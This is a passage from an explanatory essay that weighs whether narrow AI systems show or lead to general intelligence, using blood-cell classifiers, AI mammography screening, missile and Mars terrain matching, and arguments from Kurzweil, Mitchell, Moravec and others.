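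Deltadahl and colleagues adapted CytoDiffusion from Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from written descriptions. Such a program learns to remove random noise from images. To classify a cell, CytoDiffusion adds known noise to a compressed version of its image, then predicts that noise several times, each time given a different cell type as the label. If the cell is an eosinophil, the prediction should be most accurate when the model is given the label "eosinophil". The system repeats this with fresh noise, dropping unlikely types as it goes, and picks the type that gives the most accurate predictions. This takes about 1.8 seconds per image.

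This classifier has to learn what each cell type looks like, whereas an ordinary one only needs to learn what separates one type from another. Ten specialists who tried to tell its generated cells from real ones were right 52.3 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. On standard tests, it narrowly beat a strong conventional network on three collections of images and lost to it on a fourth.

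Its advantage was much clearer with types of cell it had not been trained on. Deltadahl and colleagues removed all the blasts from one training set, then tested whether the system would flag them as unfamiliar. It flagged 90.5 per cent of the blasts, compared with 28.1 per cent for a conventional model, and correctly passed 96.2 per cent of normal cells. This is a useful safeguard and goes beyond choosing from a fixed list of answers, but flagging an unfamiliar cell is much easier than identifying it.

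Deltadahl and colleagues found that CytoDiffusion's confidence score was better than six experts' own average confidence at predicting when each expert would agree with the group's consensus. They call this better than human. The comparison somewhat favours the model, though, because the experts could choose from only four levels of confidence, while the model's score could take any value.

### A competition on rare cells

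Most of these systems now do very well on common cells. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *WBCBench 2026*, ran a competition designed to be harder. It used 55,012 images from 493 patients and covered 13 cell types, including stages of immature cells that blend into one another. They put each patient's images in either the training set or the test set, so that a system couldn't benefit from recognising a familiar patient or slide. They also blurred and recoloured many of the images.

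The competition ranked 101 teams by macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each cell type. The F1 score for a type combines the share of that type's cells that a system finds with how often the system is right when it assigns that label. A program that labelled every image "mature neutrophil" would have been right for about half the test images but had a macro-F1 of only about 0.05. The winners scored 0.777.

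| Cell type | Test images | Average F1 of the ten best teams |
|---|---|---|
| Mature neutrophil | 8,188 | 0.98 |
| Lymphocyte | 4,269 | 0.96 |
| Blast | 902 | 0.87 |
| Promyelocyte (an early stage) | 48 | 0.50 |
| Band neutrophil (nearly mature) | 138 | 0.42 |
| Plasma cell | 15 | 0.15 |

Tian and colleagues blame the shortage of examples and the resemblance between neighbouring stages more than the blurring. The figure for plasma cells is based on too few images to be reliable. Band neutrophils are also hard for people to identify, since they are a stage in a gradual change and someone has to choose the boundaries. The winning team combined three pre-trained models and added a separate classifier for one rare type, and the second-placed team wrote its own formula to measure how spiky a cell looks. Sixty years after Prewitt and Mendelsohn, people were still designing measurements by hand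 for cells with too few examples for the networks to learn from.

### What fails under a new stain, scanner or hospital

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it is used on. Laboratories use different microscopes, cameras and stains, so this shift is almost certain when a blood-cell classifier is moved to another hospital. An earlier version of the CytoDiffusion paper, *Deep Generative Classification of Blood Cell Morphology* (2024), gives balanced accuracy for three systems trained on the same collection.

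| System | Original conditions | New microscope and camera | New stain as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-M (conventional) | 98.4% | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| ViT-B/16 (conventional) | 97.3% | 96.8% | 62.3% |
| CytoDiffusion | 97.9% | 98.4% | 85.9% |

A laboratory that chose by the first column would have picked EfficientNet, which would have been a poor choice if the laboratory later changed its stain. The last column comes from a small collection, and ViT's result varied a lot between training runs, but CytoDiffusion's lead is large.

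Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, ran a broader test on 15 pre-trained models, including DinoBloom. They trained a simple classifier on top of each model using the Barcelona images, then applied it unchanged to three other collections. The test covered only five common cell types. On new images from Barcelona, every model had a macro-F1 of at least 0.98. On the other three collections, the scores fell by 34 to 72 per cent. The large DinoBloom model scored highest on the Barcelona images but came tenth on a collection from a Munich laboratory, with 0.55. A medium-sized DINOv2 with no special training on cells scored 0.65 there.

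This is a harder test than the one Koch and colleagues set. They let the final classifier learn from the new hospital's labelled images, so their result shows that DinoBloom's descriptions contain useful information about unfamiliar images. Sharma and Tapadiva's result shows that a rule for using those descriptions may not work at a new hospital. The two results are compatible, just as the two measurements in the earlier example still carry information under a paler stain even though the old averages no longer fit.

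Sharma and Tapadiva's detailed results support this explanation. The main measurable change was a shift in the average values of the models' descriptions. Adjusting for the shift, without any new labels, raised the scores by about 0.06 on average, so some of the lost ability was recoverable. The adjustment that worked guessed each cell's type and then gave every type equal weight. Simply matching the average of all the new cells to the average of the old ones can make the results worse. If the new batch has many more neutrophils than the old one, its average should be different, and forcing the two to match moves every cell's description to the wrong place.

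On unfamiliar images, two of the DinoBloom models correctly identified only 16 to 20 per cent of lymphocytes and called most of the others neutrophils. A student who had learned that lymphocytes have round nuclei and neutrophils have lobed ones would seldom confuse them because of a new scanner. The classifiers had evidently relied on something other than the shape of the nucleus that correlated with cell type in Barcelona. Artificially changing the colours did not reproduce the failure, so nobody yet knows exactly what the classifiers relied on.

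The classifiers' confidence scores also gave little warning of errors on unfamiliar images. On Barcelona images, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy was less than half a percentage point. On the other collections it was about 35 points, as when a classifier reports 90 per cent confidence but is right 55 per cent of the time. A technician who finds a slide strange can slow down or ask a colleague, but the classifiers mostly labelled these images without reporting greater uncertainty.

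Scores of 0.55 to 0.70 on five types are far above guessing, which suggests that the systems learned something about cells, and people also do worse with unfamiliar equipment. But Chollet defined local generalisation as success with new cases of a familiar kind, and for these classifiers the familiar kind is closer to "white blood cells from this laboratory" than to "white blood cells".

### General-purpose models on the same images

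General-purpose models can describe many kinds of photograph, but two of them scored low at identifying blood cells. Kukuljan, Dasdelen and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of competence*, showed several such models Barcelona cells of 11 types and asked them to choose each cell's type from a list. On weighted F1, a score in which common types count for more, GPT-4o got 0.22 and Gemini 2.0 got 0.24, compared with 0.09 for random guessing. With one labelled example of each type in the prompt, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.36 and Gemini 2.0's to 0.59.

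The researchers then trained GPT-4o further on labelled cells. With 100 examples of each type it scored 0.74, but DinoBloom with a small classifier scored 0.79 with only ten. The gap was smaller when the models were trained on 200 examples of each type from Barcelona and tested on images from the Munich laboratory. DinoBloom scored 0.54 and GPT-4o scored 0.50. Even this small lead may overstate how well DinoBloom handles unfamiliar images. Kukuljan and colleagues treated the Munich images as new to both models, but Sharma and Tapadiva identified them as a collection that DinoBloom had trained on without labels.

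GPT-4o's explanations sounded better than they were. After the model had extra training, a specialist rated nearly all its explanations excellent when it had named the cell correctly, but 30 per cent poor or misleading when it had not. The poor or misleading ones often described the typical features of the type the model had named instead of those in the picture. One described a kidney-shaped nucleus as segmented. The original GPT-4o was about equally confident whether it was right or wrong.

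On an easier test, however, a general-purpose model beat a specialised one. In *Evaluating Cell Type Inference in Vision Language Models Under Varying Visual Context*, Singhal and Singhal (2025) gave GPT-4.1 one labelled picture of each of four common white-cell types. It classified 92.0 per cent of new images correctly, compared with 71.1 per cent for a small convolutional network trained for the task. On ten types of bone-marrow cell, the network did better, scoring 77.9 per cent to GPT-4.1's 48.9. The network was simple, and on the four-type test it had less to learn from than the number of images suggests, because most of them are altered copies of a few hundred originals. GPT-4.1 may also have seen this popular image collection during training.

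If it hadn't, learning to sort four cell types from four pictures is a more flexible ability than any dedicated classifier here has shown. Chollet would want to count it for less, because vast prior knowledge made it possible. All the general-purpose models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and such models have since improved a great deal at other tasks, including chess. Their low scores on difficult cells are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do.

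### From accurate images to better care

Some researchers have moved from naming cells to diagnosing patients. In *AI-based hematological malignancy prediction from peripheral blood smears*, Dasdelen, Kukuljan and colleagues (2026) built cAItomorph, which uses DinoBloom to describe 500 cells from a patient. It combines the descriptions into a probability for each of eight groups, seven of diseases or reactions and one of healthy people. They used the results of bone-marrow and genetic tests as the correct answers. Among 409 people whose data they had held back from training, the system chose the right group 72 per cent of the time. When deciding only whether someone had a blood cancer or related malignancy, it detected 94 per cent of the 268 cases, missing about 16, and correctly ruled out malignancy in 83 per cent of the other people.

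Dasdelen and colleagues estimate that doctors who followed its advice could have cut the share of unnecessary bone-marrow samples from 13.5 to 8.7 per cent while still catching all 46 acute leukaemias. However, no doctor actually followed the advice, and doctors might use it differently in practice. The data also came from one laboratory's records, and the healthy group were all stem-cell donors. The researchers call for a test on new patients in several centres.

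Breast screening offers an example of such a test. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to one of two ways of reading their X-rays. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the other. In the AI group, software sorted the examinations into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, and helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings. In the other group, two radiologists read every examination.

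The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which Gommers and colleagues define as breast cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. This is a better measure than accuracy on stored images because it reflects what happened to the women afterwards. It also guards against overrating software that finds many extra cancers that would never have caused trouble, because finding those alone would not lower the rate.

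HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports an interval cancer rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference, about 82 women against 93, could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that the AI method was not appreciably worse, and it did. The medical reference service epocrates reports that screening with AI also caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and that false alarms were equally rare in both groups. Together with the reduced workload for radiologists, these results are good evidence of a practical benefit, although the trial did not measure deaths.

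The benefit comes from the software, the radiologists and the rules for dividing the work between them, so it doesn't measure how well the software performs alone. It also isn't evidence of how general the software is, because a system can save lives by doing only one thing, as a smoke alarm does.

### What blood cells support

A classifier's ability to identify white blood cells does not support conclusion A, that the system itself is generally intelligent. Identifying the common types hardly requires wide ability, since even an electrical counter can sort them, so the likelihood ratio for a success there is close to 1. Rare cells and images from unfamiliar laboratories are better tests of general ability, and the dedicated systems do much worse on them. GPT-4.1's success from single examples is slightly better evidence, but it concerns the abilities of a general-purpose model, not those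 of the classifiers.

The case for conclusion B, that the methods lead towards general intelligence, is stronger here than for Deep Blue. The same kind of network can learn from cells, mammograms or holiday photographs, and what DINOv2 learned from everyday images carried over to blood cells. But researchers mostly built general methods for images first and then applied them to cells, so the blood-cell systems are better described as having benefited from progress in machine vision than as steps towards something broader. The systems Kurzweil could cite in 2001 support B less, because they had learned to sort one kind of picture and contributed nothing to other tasks. None of this work tests whether a machine can plan, hold a conversation or pursue a goal.

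Blood-cell recognition gives conclusion C, that general machine intelligence is possible, a little support that chess could not. Experts recognise a monocyte partly by a trained eye that they can't fully put into words. Networks that learn from labelled examples have shown that a machine can acquire a skill nobody could spell out for it. The networks' failures under a new stain don't count against C, because they are failures of particular systems with limited training, and some have already proved partly repairable.

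## Terrain matching in cruise missiles: what the missile computes

A cruise missile is a pilotless aircraft that flies a planned route to a target, and Kurzweil counted its guidance among the successes of narrow AI. Guidance in this loose sense covers three jobs that *Guidance and Navigation in the Global Engagement Department* (Riedel, Hall and colleagues, 2010) separates: navigation works out where the vehicle is, guidance proper works out how to get from there to the aim point, and control moves the vehicle accordingly. Navigation looks most like intelligence, because the machine has to recognise a place it has never visited.

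### Why a missile needs a map

The basic method is inertial navigation. Instruments inside the missile measure every change in its speed and direction, and a computer adds these up to estimate how far and in which direction it has travelled from its starting point. This needs no outside signal, but small errors add up too. Suppose someone walks 10 kilometres through thick fog, counting paces, and overestimates the length of each pace by 1 per cent. They end up about 100 metres from where they think they are. Counting more carefully from then on won't remove that error. To correct it, they need to recognise something on their map, such as a bridge.

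Map matching makes this kind of correction automatically. The American aircraft manufacturer Chance-Vought proposed the version that uses terrain in the late 1950s, according to Golden's *Terrain Contour Matching (TERCOM)* (1980). The early Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile, used two kinds of map matching, one based on ground height and the other on pictures of the ground. Both supplied only occasional corrections, and the inertial system navigated in between.

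### Matching heights

Terrain Contour Matching (TERCOM) uses a radar altimeter to measure the rise and fall of the ground along the missile's path. The computer then looks for the part of a stored map that fits these measurements best.

In a toy version, the map is a single row of eight heights, and the missile has measured five, which could fit in four places. For each place, the computer calculates the mean absolute difference, which is the average difference between the measured and stored heights, ignoring plus and minus signs. It chooses the place where this average is smallest. The missile measures 68, 63, 44, 52 and 77 metres over hills, and 48, 52, 49, 53 and 47 metres over a plain.

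| Starting place | Stored heights, hills | Mean difference | Stored heights, plain | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40, 55, 70, 60, 45 | 20.4 | 50, 51, 50, 49, 50 | 2.2 |
| Second | 55, 70, 60, 45, 50 | 14.0 | 51, 50, 49, 50, 51 | 2.4 |
| Third (correct) | 70, 60, 45, 50, 80 | 2.2 | 50, 49, 50, 51, 50 | 2.2 |
| Fourth | 60, 45, 50, 80, 65 | 14.4 | 49, 50, 51, 50, 50 | 2.2 |

Over the hills, the third place fits far better than the others, although none of the five measurements is exactly right. Over the plain, the measurements contain the same errors and fit the correct place as well as they did over the hills, but they fit two wrong places equally well. A close match shows where the missile is only if other places would match badly, just as passing a test is evidence of wide ability only if narrow systems would usually fail it.

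### Matching pictures

The Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator (DSMAC) compares a picture of the ground with a stored one to give a more precise position. Irani and Christ (1994), in *Image Processing for Tomahawk Scene Matching*, explain that the stored picture may be months old, so the light, shadows and plants may have changed. The system therefore reduces both pictures to coarse black-and-white patterns. Roughly, a point becomes white if it is brighter than its surroundings and black if it is darker. A field looks duller under cloud than in sunshine, but if it is still brighter than the wood beside it, its part of the pattern stays the same.

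The computer tries the new pattern at every position on the stored one and counts the matching pixels. Two unrelated patterns agree at about half their pixels by chance. If a pattern had 1,000 pixels, most wrong positions would have around 500 matches, so a position with 700 would stand out even though 300 pixels disagreed.

The highest score can be in the wrong place, so the system takes several pictures in a row. The inertial instruments measure how far the missile moved between pictures, and the matched positions should be that far apart. In the earlier version, at least two of three consecutive positions had to agree with the missile's motion, or the system made no correction. A later version allowed for the motion and added up the scores from several pictures. A wrong position that scores well in one picture usually scores poorly in the next, so the system could find the right position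 even when it could not do so from any single picture.

### What people did before launch

The matching works only over places the missile can match to a stored map, so analysts searched reconnaissance pictures in advance for suitable scenes and made the reference maps. They then forecast how reliably each map would match by marking features likely to change and using mathematical models to estimate how much agreement would be lost.

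In one example, Irani and Christ compared a summer picture of a town with many trees to one taken after the leaves had fallen, and judged that a map made from the summer picture was unlikely to match reliably in winter. Analysts also checked maps against newer pictures at planned intervals and replaced the maps when too much had changed. So the system coped with the seasons partly because people had worked out how much change it could tolerate.

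The same was true of matching by height. Riedel and colleagues write that designers of terrain-matching systems in the 1950s and 1960s lacked maps of the right places and didn't yet understand what makes a map reliable. They call the careful choice of terrain "the key to success" for TERCOM.

| Question | Who or what answered it |
|---|---|
| Where should the missile go, and by what route? | People |
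| Which places along the way could it recognise? | People, using pictures, maps and test results |
| Will those places still look the same on the day? | People, with the help of computer models |
| Which part of the stored map fits the new measurements best? | The missile |
| Do successive matches agree with the missile's motion? | The missile |
| Is the map out of date? | People |

The two questions assigned to the missile are the easiest to state as arithmetic. The others require knowledge of the world, such as that trees lose their leaves and shadows move. People also did the learning. One series of test flights in 1991 produced nearly 10,000 pictures, which engineers could use to check their forecasts, but the matching program did not improve with practice. In Chollet's terms, the developers had supplied most of the skill.

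### Statistics or intelligence?

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted an independent check on TERCOM, partly because the manufacturer's model of its errors accounted for only about 38 per cent of the variation in flight-test results. In *TERCOM Performance*, Cannon and Carl (1974) analysed the system as a "nearest-prototype classifier". Each strip of the stored map is a prototype, and the computer assigns the measured strip to the prototype it most resembles. This is the same kind of pattern recognition as assigning a blood cell to the type whose average measurements are closest to its own.

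They also explained when choosing the smallest mean absolute difference is the best possible method. It is best if the errors are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, in which large errors become steadily rarer. The probability of getting the measured heights at a given place is then proportional to

e^(−total difference ÷ b)

where e is about 2.718 and b is the average size of an error. In the hill example, the differences add up to 11 metres at the correct place and 70 metres at the second. If b is 5 metres, the measurements are e^(59 ÷ 5), or about 133,000, times more probable at the correct place. Over the plain, the totals are 11 and 12, and the ratio is only 1.2. These are likelihood ratios. If every place is equally probable to begin with, choosing the smallest difference amounts to applying Bayes' rule and taking the most probable place.

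That is a complete statistical account of the method. But as McDermott argued in defence of Deep Blue, finding unintelligent steps inside a system doesn't show that the system has no intelligence. People may also find their way by doing something similar. Tsai's *Introduction to the Scene Matching Missile Guidance Technologies* (1996) describes scene matching as a simulation of how people locate themselves by memorising, observing and comparing. Cannon and Carl did their study at a medical research laboratory, as part of a project on applying biological principles to the Air Force's problems.

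The system also has abilities that we would credit in a person. It reaches a correct result from measurements that are all slightly wrong, and it handles views that differ from anything in its memory. The earlier version of DSMAC also gave no answer when its matches were inconsistent, a safeguard that most of the blood-cell classifiers lacked when given images from an unfamiliar laboratory.

However, the program has no representation of the things the missile flies over. It stores a hill as a run of larger numbers and a road as a line of white or black pixels. If someone entered musical pitches in place of heights, the same comparison would find five notes in a stored tune. The program stores the target only as a position, without representing what is there or why anyone wants to reach it. If there were a lake where the map showed a field, the program would only compute a lower match score,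 whereas a pilot might think of a flood or a new reservoir and navigate by the shape of the shoreline.

Cannon and Carl found another example of this limitation. In their simulations, TERCOM sometimes matched the measurements to the wrong place even when they were almost free of error. They traced the problem to a flaw in how the program adjusted the heights before comparing them, and proposed a small change that fixed it. TERCOM could not detect the flaw itself because it only searches for the closest match.

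Some of TERCOM's failures are more revealing than others. Cannon and Carl concluded that it can't work over nearly flat ground, but neither could a human navigator who had only the same heights, because they vary too little to identify a position. TERCOM also can't find its position on unmapped ground, though a person there could at least explore and draw a map. The mismatch between summer and winter is better evidence of a lack of understanding, since most people would recognise their own street after the leaves had fallen.

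So terrain matching is both statistics and, in a thin sense, intelligence. It does one part of a navigator's job well, but people had to do the rest beforehand. Whether it gets called AI depends on more than the method. *NASA Developing AI to Steer Using Landmarks* (Hille, 2022) describes an engineer teaching "an AI machine" to navigate by features on the Moon's horizon. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) announced in 2026 that a Mars rover could match its own pictures to a map, it called the software an algorithm and used the term artificial intelligence for a different system that helps to plan routes. The AI effect can't fully explain these labels, because some landmark navigation is still called AI and some is not.

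### From missiles to Mars

Space engineers call the same approach terrain-relative navigation. *Passive Optical Terrain Relative Navigation Using APLNav* (Adams, Criss and Shankar, 2008) describes a prototype for landing on the Moon, derived directly from DSMAC. The technique's best-known success came on 18 February 2021, when it helped NASA land the Perseverance rover in Jezero Crater on Mars, a site NASA had originally considered too dangerous.

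*Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance* (Zheng, Shamah and colleagues, 2022) describes a landing in a crater with cliffs, rocks and dunes from which a rover could not escape. People identified these hazards in orbital pictures before launch. During the descent, a computer compared pictures from the lander's camera with a stored map and combined the result with inertial measurements. A second program then chose the safest spot the lander could reach with its remaining fuel. The lander touched down 5 metres from that spot, within the required 60 metres.

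JPL's *Terrain Relative Navigation* describes the matching as "traditional template matching". The system first matched 15 landmarks across three pictures to get a rough position, then up to 150 in each picture to refine it. As with the missiles, this took extensive preparation, and NASA reports that the team tested the system from a helicopter over similar ground on Earth and simulated thousands of landings. Choosing a landing spot goes beyond what TERCOM did because it weighs safety against what is reachable, but people had already marked the dangerous ground and written the rule for choosing.

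The rover has the same problem with drift. It estimates its movement by comparing successive pictures, and its software assumes an error of at least 5 per cent of the distance travelled. *Enabling Long & Precise Drives for The Perseverance Mars Rover* (Verma, Nash and colleagues, 2024) describes a 656-metre drive during which the uncertainty grew to 33 metres. As the uncertainty grows, the software widens the forbidden zones around hazards. On the third day of another drive, the rover stopped after only 14 metres because these zones had blocked its way.

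Mapping specialists on Earth used to correct the drift by comparing the rover's panoramas with pictures from orbit, which could take a day or more. Verma and colleagues wrote software to do this on the rover. It converts the panorama into a view from above and records whether each point is brighter than each of its eight neighbours. It then counts how many of these comparisons come out differently on the stored map, and also compares heights. DSMAC does basically the same thing when it counts matching pixels, and both methods tolerate changes in lighting for much the same reason.

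In a test on 264 panoramas, 99 per cent of the software's positions were within 0.93 metres of those the specialists had found. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover first used the software in regular operations on 2 February 2026, and that it takes about two minutes. Kurzweil's claim that machines do such tasks as well as people is therefore true of this one. The test could not show that the software was better than the specialists, because it used their positions as the correct answers.

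These later systems are clearly more accurate than the early ones. They are also more robust, since the panoramas included rocks, plains and dunes in every Martian season, and were taken wherever the rover happened to stop rather than at places analysts had picked for easy matching. In Chollet's terms, this is still local generalisation, but over a wider range of cases. It is not a step towards general intelligence, because the software still does one task and needs people to supply a map. Verma and colleagues mention that other researchers have trained neural networks for the task, but that these typically need a lot of training data, and that large ones may be hard to run on a rover's limited computers. The old method was more practical for a narrow job with a good map.

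### What terrain matching adds to the argument

This case does not support conclusion A, that the system itself is generally intelligent. The missile's computer compares rows of numbers or patterns of pixels, and a system with broad abilities would be hardly more likely to succeed at that than a narrow one. The planners showed much more general ability than the missile did, because they had to anticipate what might change between making the map and using it.

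Terrain matching gives weaker support to conclusion B, that the methods lead towards general intelligence, than AlphaZero or the newer blood-cell networks do, because those systems learn their skills. Finding the closest match and combining uncertain measurements are useful in many fields, and any mobile robot needs a way to determine its position, so terrain matching could supply a component of a more general machine. But engineers have been improving it since the late 1950s and have produced only better position fixes, which is some evidence against the idea that narrow systems become general simply by getting better at what they do.

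Terrain matching modestly supports conclusion C, that general machine intelligence is possible. The missile and the Mars lander had to act on imperfect measurements of real ground, with nobody to correct them on the way. Chess programs receive exact descriptions of an artificial world, so a sceptic could argue that machines succeed only when people have simplified the problem first. Terrain matching only partly weakens that argument, because people still simplified the problem a great deal by choosing the places and making the maps.

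## Whether many narrow skills add up to general intelligence

A missile computer doesn't become more general by getting better at finding its position. Kurzweil could reply that no single system has to become general, because each one adds a skill to a collection that engineers will eventually combine into general intelligence.

### Kurzweil's ladder

Kurzweil described the route in *Passing the Turing Test*, a passage from his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*. He expected people to argue for years over whether a machine had really passed the test, so he divided passing into four levels.

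| Level | What computers can do | Kurzweil's date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate programs arguably match people in separate fields, such as diagnosing illness, composing music or playing chess | Already true in 1990 |
| 2 | Computers clearly match or beat people at a wide variety of tasks, and people rely on them | About 2000 |
| 3 | A single system arguably passes the full Turing test | First reports between 2000 and 2010, then decades of controversy |
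| 4 | No reasonable person who knows the field doubts that computers can pass | Between 2020 and 2070 |

Levels 1 and 2 describe many programs, while levels 3 and 4 require a single system that can do everything. Kurzweil knew this was a large step. In *A (Kind of) Turing Test*, from the same book, he wrote that the full test was still out of reach because it demanded "too many high-level cognitive skills in a single system". He thought level 4 would also take advanced language understanding, vast stores of commonsense information and subtle, abstract decision-making. But he did not explain how programs for chess and diagnosis would lead to any of these. He later predicted that narrow AI would "continue to become less narrow" as developers combined methods, which is only the outline of an answer.

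The accumulation argument needs three premises:

1. Each new narrow skill is progress towards general intelligence.
2. The skills that machines still lack are much like the ones they have.
3. Engineers can join separate skills into one system that uses them together.

### Climbing trees to reach the Moon

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell rejects the first premise. She lists four fallacies behind overconfident AI forecasts, the first being the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the early machine-translation researcher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The mistake is to treat an early success as the first step on a continuous path to the final goal. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to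 climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

A monkey climbing a tree gets slightly nearer to the Moon. The claim that it is making progress towards reaching the Moon is absurd because we know how far away the Moon is and how tall trees grow, so better climbing will never be enough. Nobody has the equivalent figures for machine intelligence. The comparison therefore shows that we can't tell from an impressive success alone whether the same approach will go much further, but it doesn't prove that narrow AI is a dead end.

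Mitchell's examples of systems that people hailed as first steps toward general intelligence are Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering program Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The first two fit her argument well, since today's general-purpose models owe little to either. But GPT-3 turned out to be a step, because OpenAI's later and much broader models continued the same line of work. It was also less narrow than the other two, as it could attempt many kinds of task without a separate program for each.

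Like Dreyfus, Mitchell saw common sense as the main obstacle. She argued that neural networks often learn shortcuts, statistical patterns that give right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and that they struggle to apply what they learn in new contexts. Some of this is now dated. HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, describes a scene, such as a woman trying to bath a dog that keeps running away, and asks which of four continuations is most plausible. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) compared 591 language models, and the median model got 82 per cent of these questions right. But Mitchell had warned that researchers name tests after the abilities they hope to measure. A model that exploits patterns in the wording could do well on a commonsense test without having much common sense.

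### The skills that come last

Moravec's paradox is a reason to doubt that the skills machines lack resemble the ones they have. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He argued that our ancestors had perhaps a billion years to evolve perception and movement, so we do these things without noticing how hard they are, while deliberate reasoning evolved recently and we find it difficult.

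If he was right, a list of tasks that machines have mastered is a biased sample of human abilities, because it starts with the ones that suit machines. Suppose general intelligence requires ten skills. The first takes engineers one year, and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. After 31 years they would have five of the ten skills, but all ten would take 1,023 years, so they would have done only 3 per cent of the work. Now suppose the first skill takes 16 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Engineers would again have five skills after 31 years, but they would finish the other five within another year.

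Counting skills can't distinguish these two cases. The accumulation argument depends on whether mastering one skill makes the next one cheaper.

Moravec's paradox describes the order in which machines acquire skills and doesn't show that they will never acquire the late ones. Mitchell's examples of things people do without much thought include making sense of what we see, holding a conversation and walking down a crowded pavement. Machines now routinely hold conversations, and those that read blood cells have some of the trained perception that, on Moravec's account, should arrive late.

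### Whether the next skill gets cheaper

It has become easier to give machines new skills. In the 1980s, engineers built expert systems by writing down the rules that specialists said they followed. According to Mitchell, these systems often failed in new situations because the specialists also relied on common sense that nobody had put into the program. Networks that learn from examples avoid some of this problem, since nobody has to state the rules. The methods also apply more widely. Mitchell notes that deep neural networks came to be used for speech recognition, translation, image recognition, game playing and predicting protein shapes.

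Hardware has changed in the same direction. IBM designed Deep Blue's chips for chess alone, but the parallel processors that train one neural network can train another for a different purpose. When a company pays for better processors to translate documents, researchers working on medical images benefit too.

However, two systems can share a method and a machine without sharing any skill, as AlphaZero's separate networks for chess and Go did. Rodney Brooks, another computer scientist whom Mitchell quotes, suspects that faster hardware kept researchers believing they were making progress when perhaps they weren't. The collection of skills will probably grow quickly as they become easier to build, but that doesn't explain how it would become a single system.

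### The claim that no collection could be enough

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) that general machine intelligence is impossible, however many narrow systems people build. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument before answering it. In short, it runs:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
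2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. This requires a mathematical model that predicts how the brain behaves.
4. No one can make such a model of a complex system.
5. So artificial general intelligence is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean one whose behaviour depends on more of its history than the last step or two, and about which averaging over time or space loses information. They argue that any approximate model of such a system must fail because its predictions will diverge exponentially from reality.

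Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, replies that Landgrebe and Smith confuse two meanings of "cannot". They give evidence that no known mathematics can fully model a complex system, but they need to show that no mathematics ever could. Alan Turing met that standard when he proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof and rely partly on the opinions of eminent physicists.

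Rapaport also denies that a machine needs to emulate the brain, which would mean copying how it works inside. A simulation only has to produce the same results, and it doesn't have to be perfect. People act on incomplete models of the world, misunderstand puns and respond badly in emergencies, so it would be odd to require perfection of a machine. He compares the argument to saying that the only way to reach the Moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. A rocket can get there, though he adds that we may still need a ladder to climb into it.

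Another, more practical answer to the point about drifting predictions is that a machine doesn't need an accurate long-range forecast of the world if it keeps observing it. A cruise missile's estimate of its own position drifts too, but the missile corrects it by taking new measurements.

One of Landgrebe and Smith's more specific claims was that it was impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network whose replies would suit a conversation as a whole. Rapaport observed in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably gave such replies already, although he denied that it understood them. His answer defeats the argument for impossibility, but it doesn't show that general machine intelligence is possible, and it doesn't support the idea that narrow skills will add up to it.

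### How one model came to have many skills

Broad ability arrived by another route. A language model works through a text one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. During training, a computer calculates a penalty for each guess:

penalty = −log₂(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If p was 1/2, the penalty is 1 bit. If it was 1/1,024, the penalty is 10 bits. The computer then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

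This one objective rewards a huge variety of skills because people write about nearly everything. Predicting what follows "The capital of Norway is" takes geography, and completing "17 × 6 =" takes arithmetic. A model will predict the end of a computer program better if it can follow what the program does, and the end of a detective story better if it can work out who did it.

The same parameters have to serve all these purposes and can't store a copy of everything in the training text. Training therefore favours patterns that are useful in many places. Keeping track of who did what to whom helps with novels, court reports and meeting minutes. Reasoning step by step helps with proofs and with finding software bugs. This is probably why the skills developed together in one model, although researchers can't yet trace most of them inside the network.

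Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes how models trained to predict largely unfiltered web text quickly overtook specialised models at one language task after another. The results surprised people who had built specialised language programs. Developers have since trained models further to follow instructions, reason at length and use other software.

Kurzweil himself had written a program distantly related to these models. His Cybernetic Poet built a model of word sequences from the work of one or more poets and used it to write new stanzas. He mixed its stanzas with human ones, 28 in all, and asked people to tell which were which. Thirteen adults were right 63 per cent of the time, and three children did no better than guessing. He presented the program as a success in one narrow field, and it could not have been more general with only a few poets to learn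 from. Models of word sequences became general only when researchers combined much more powerful networks with text on every subject.

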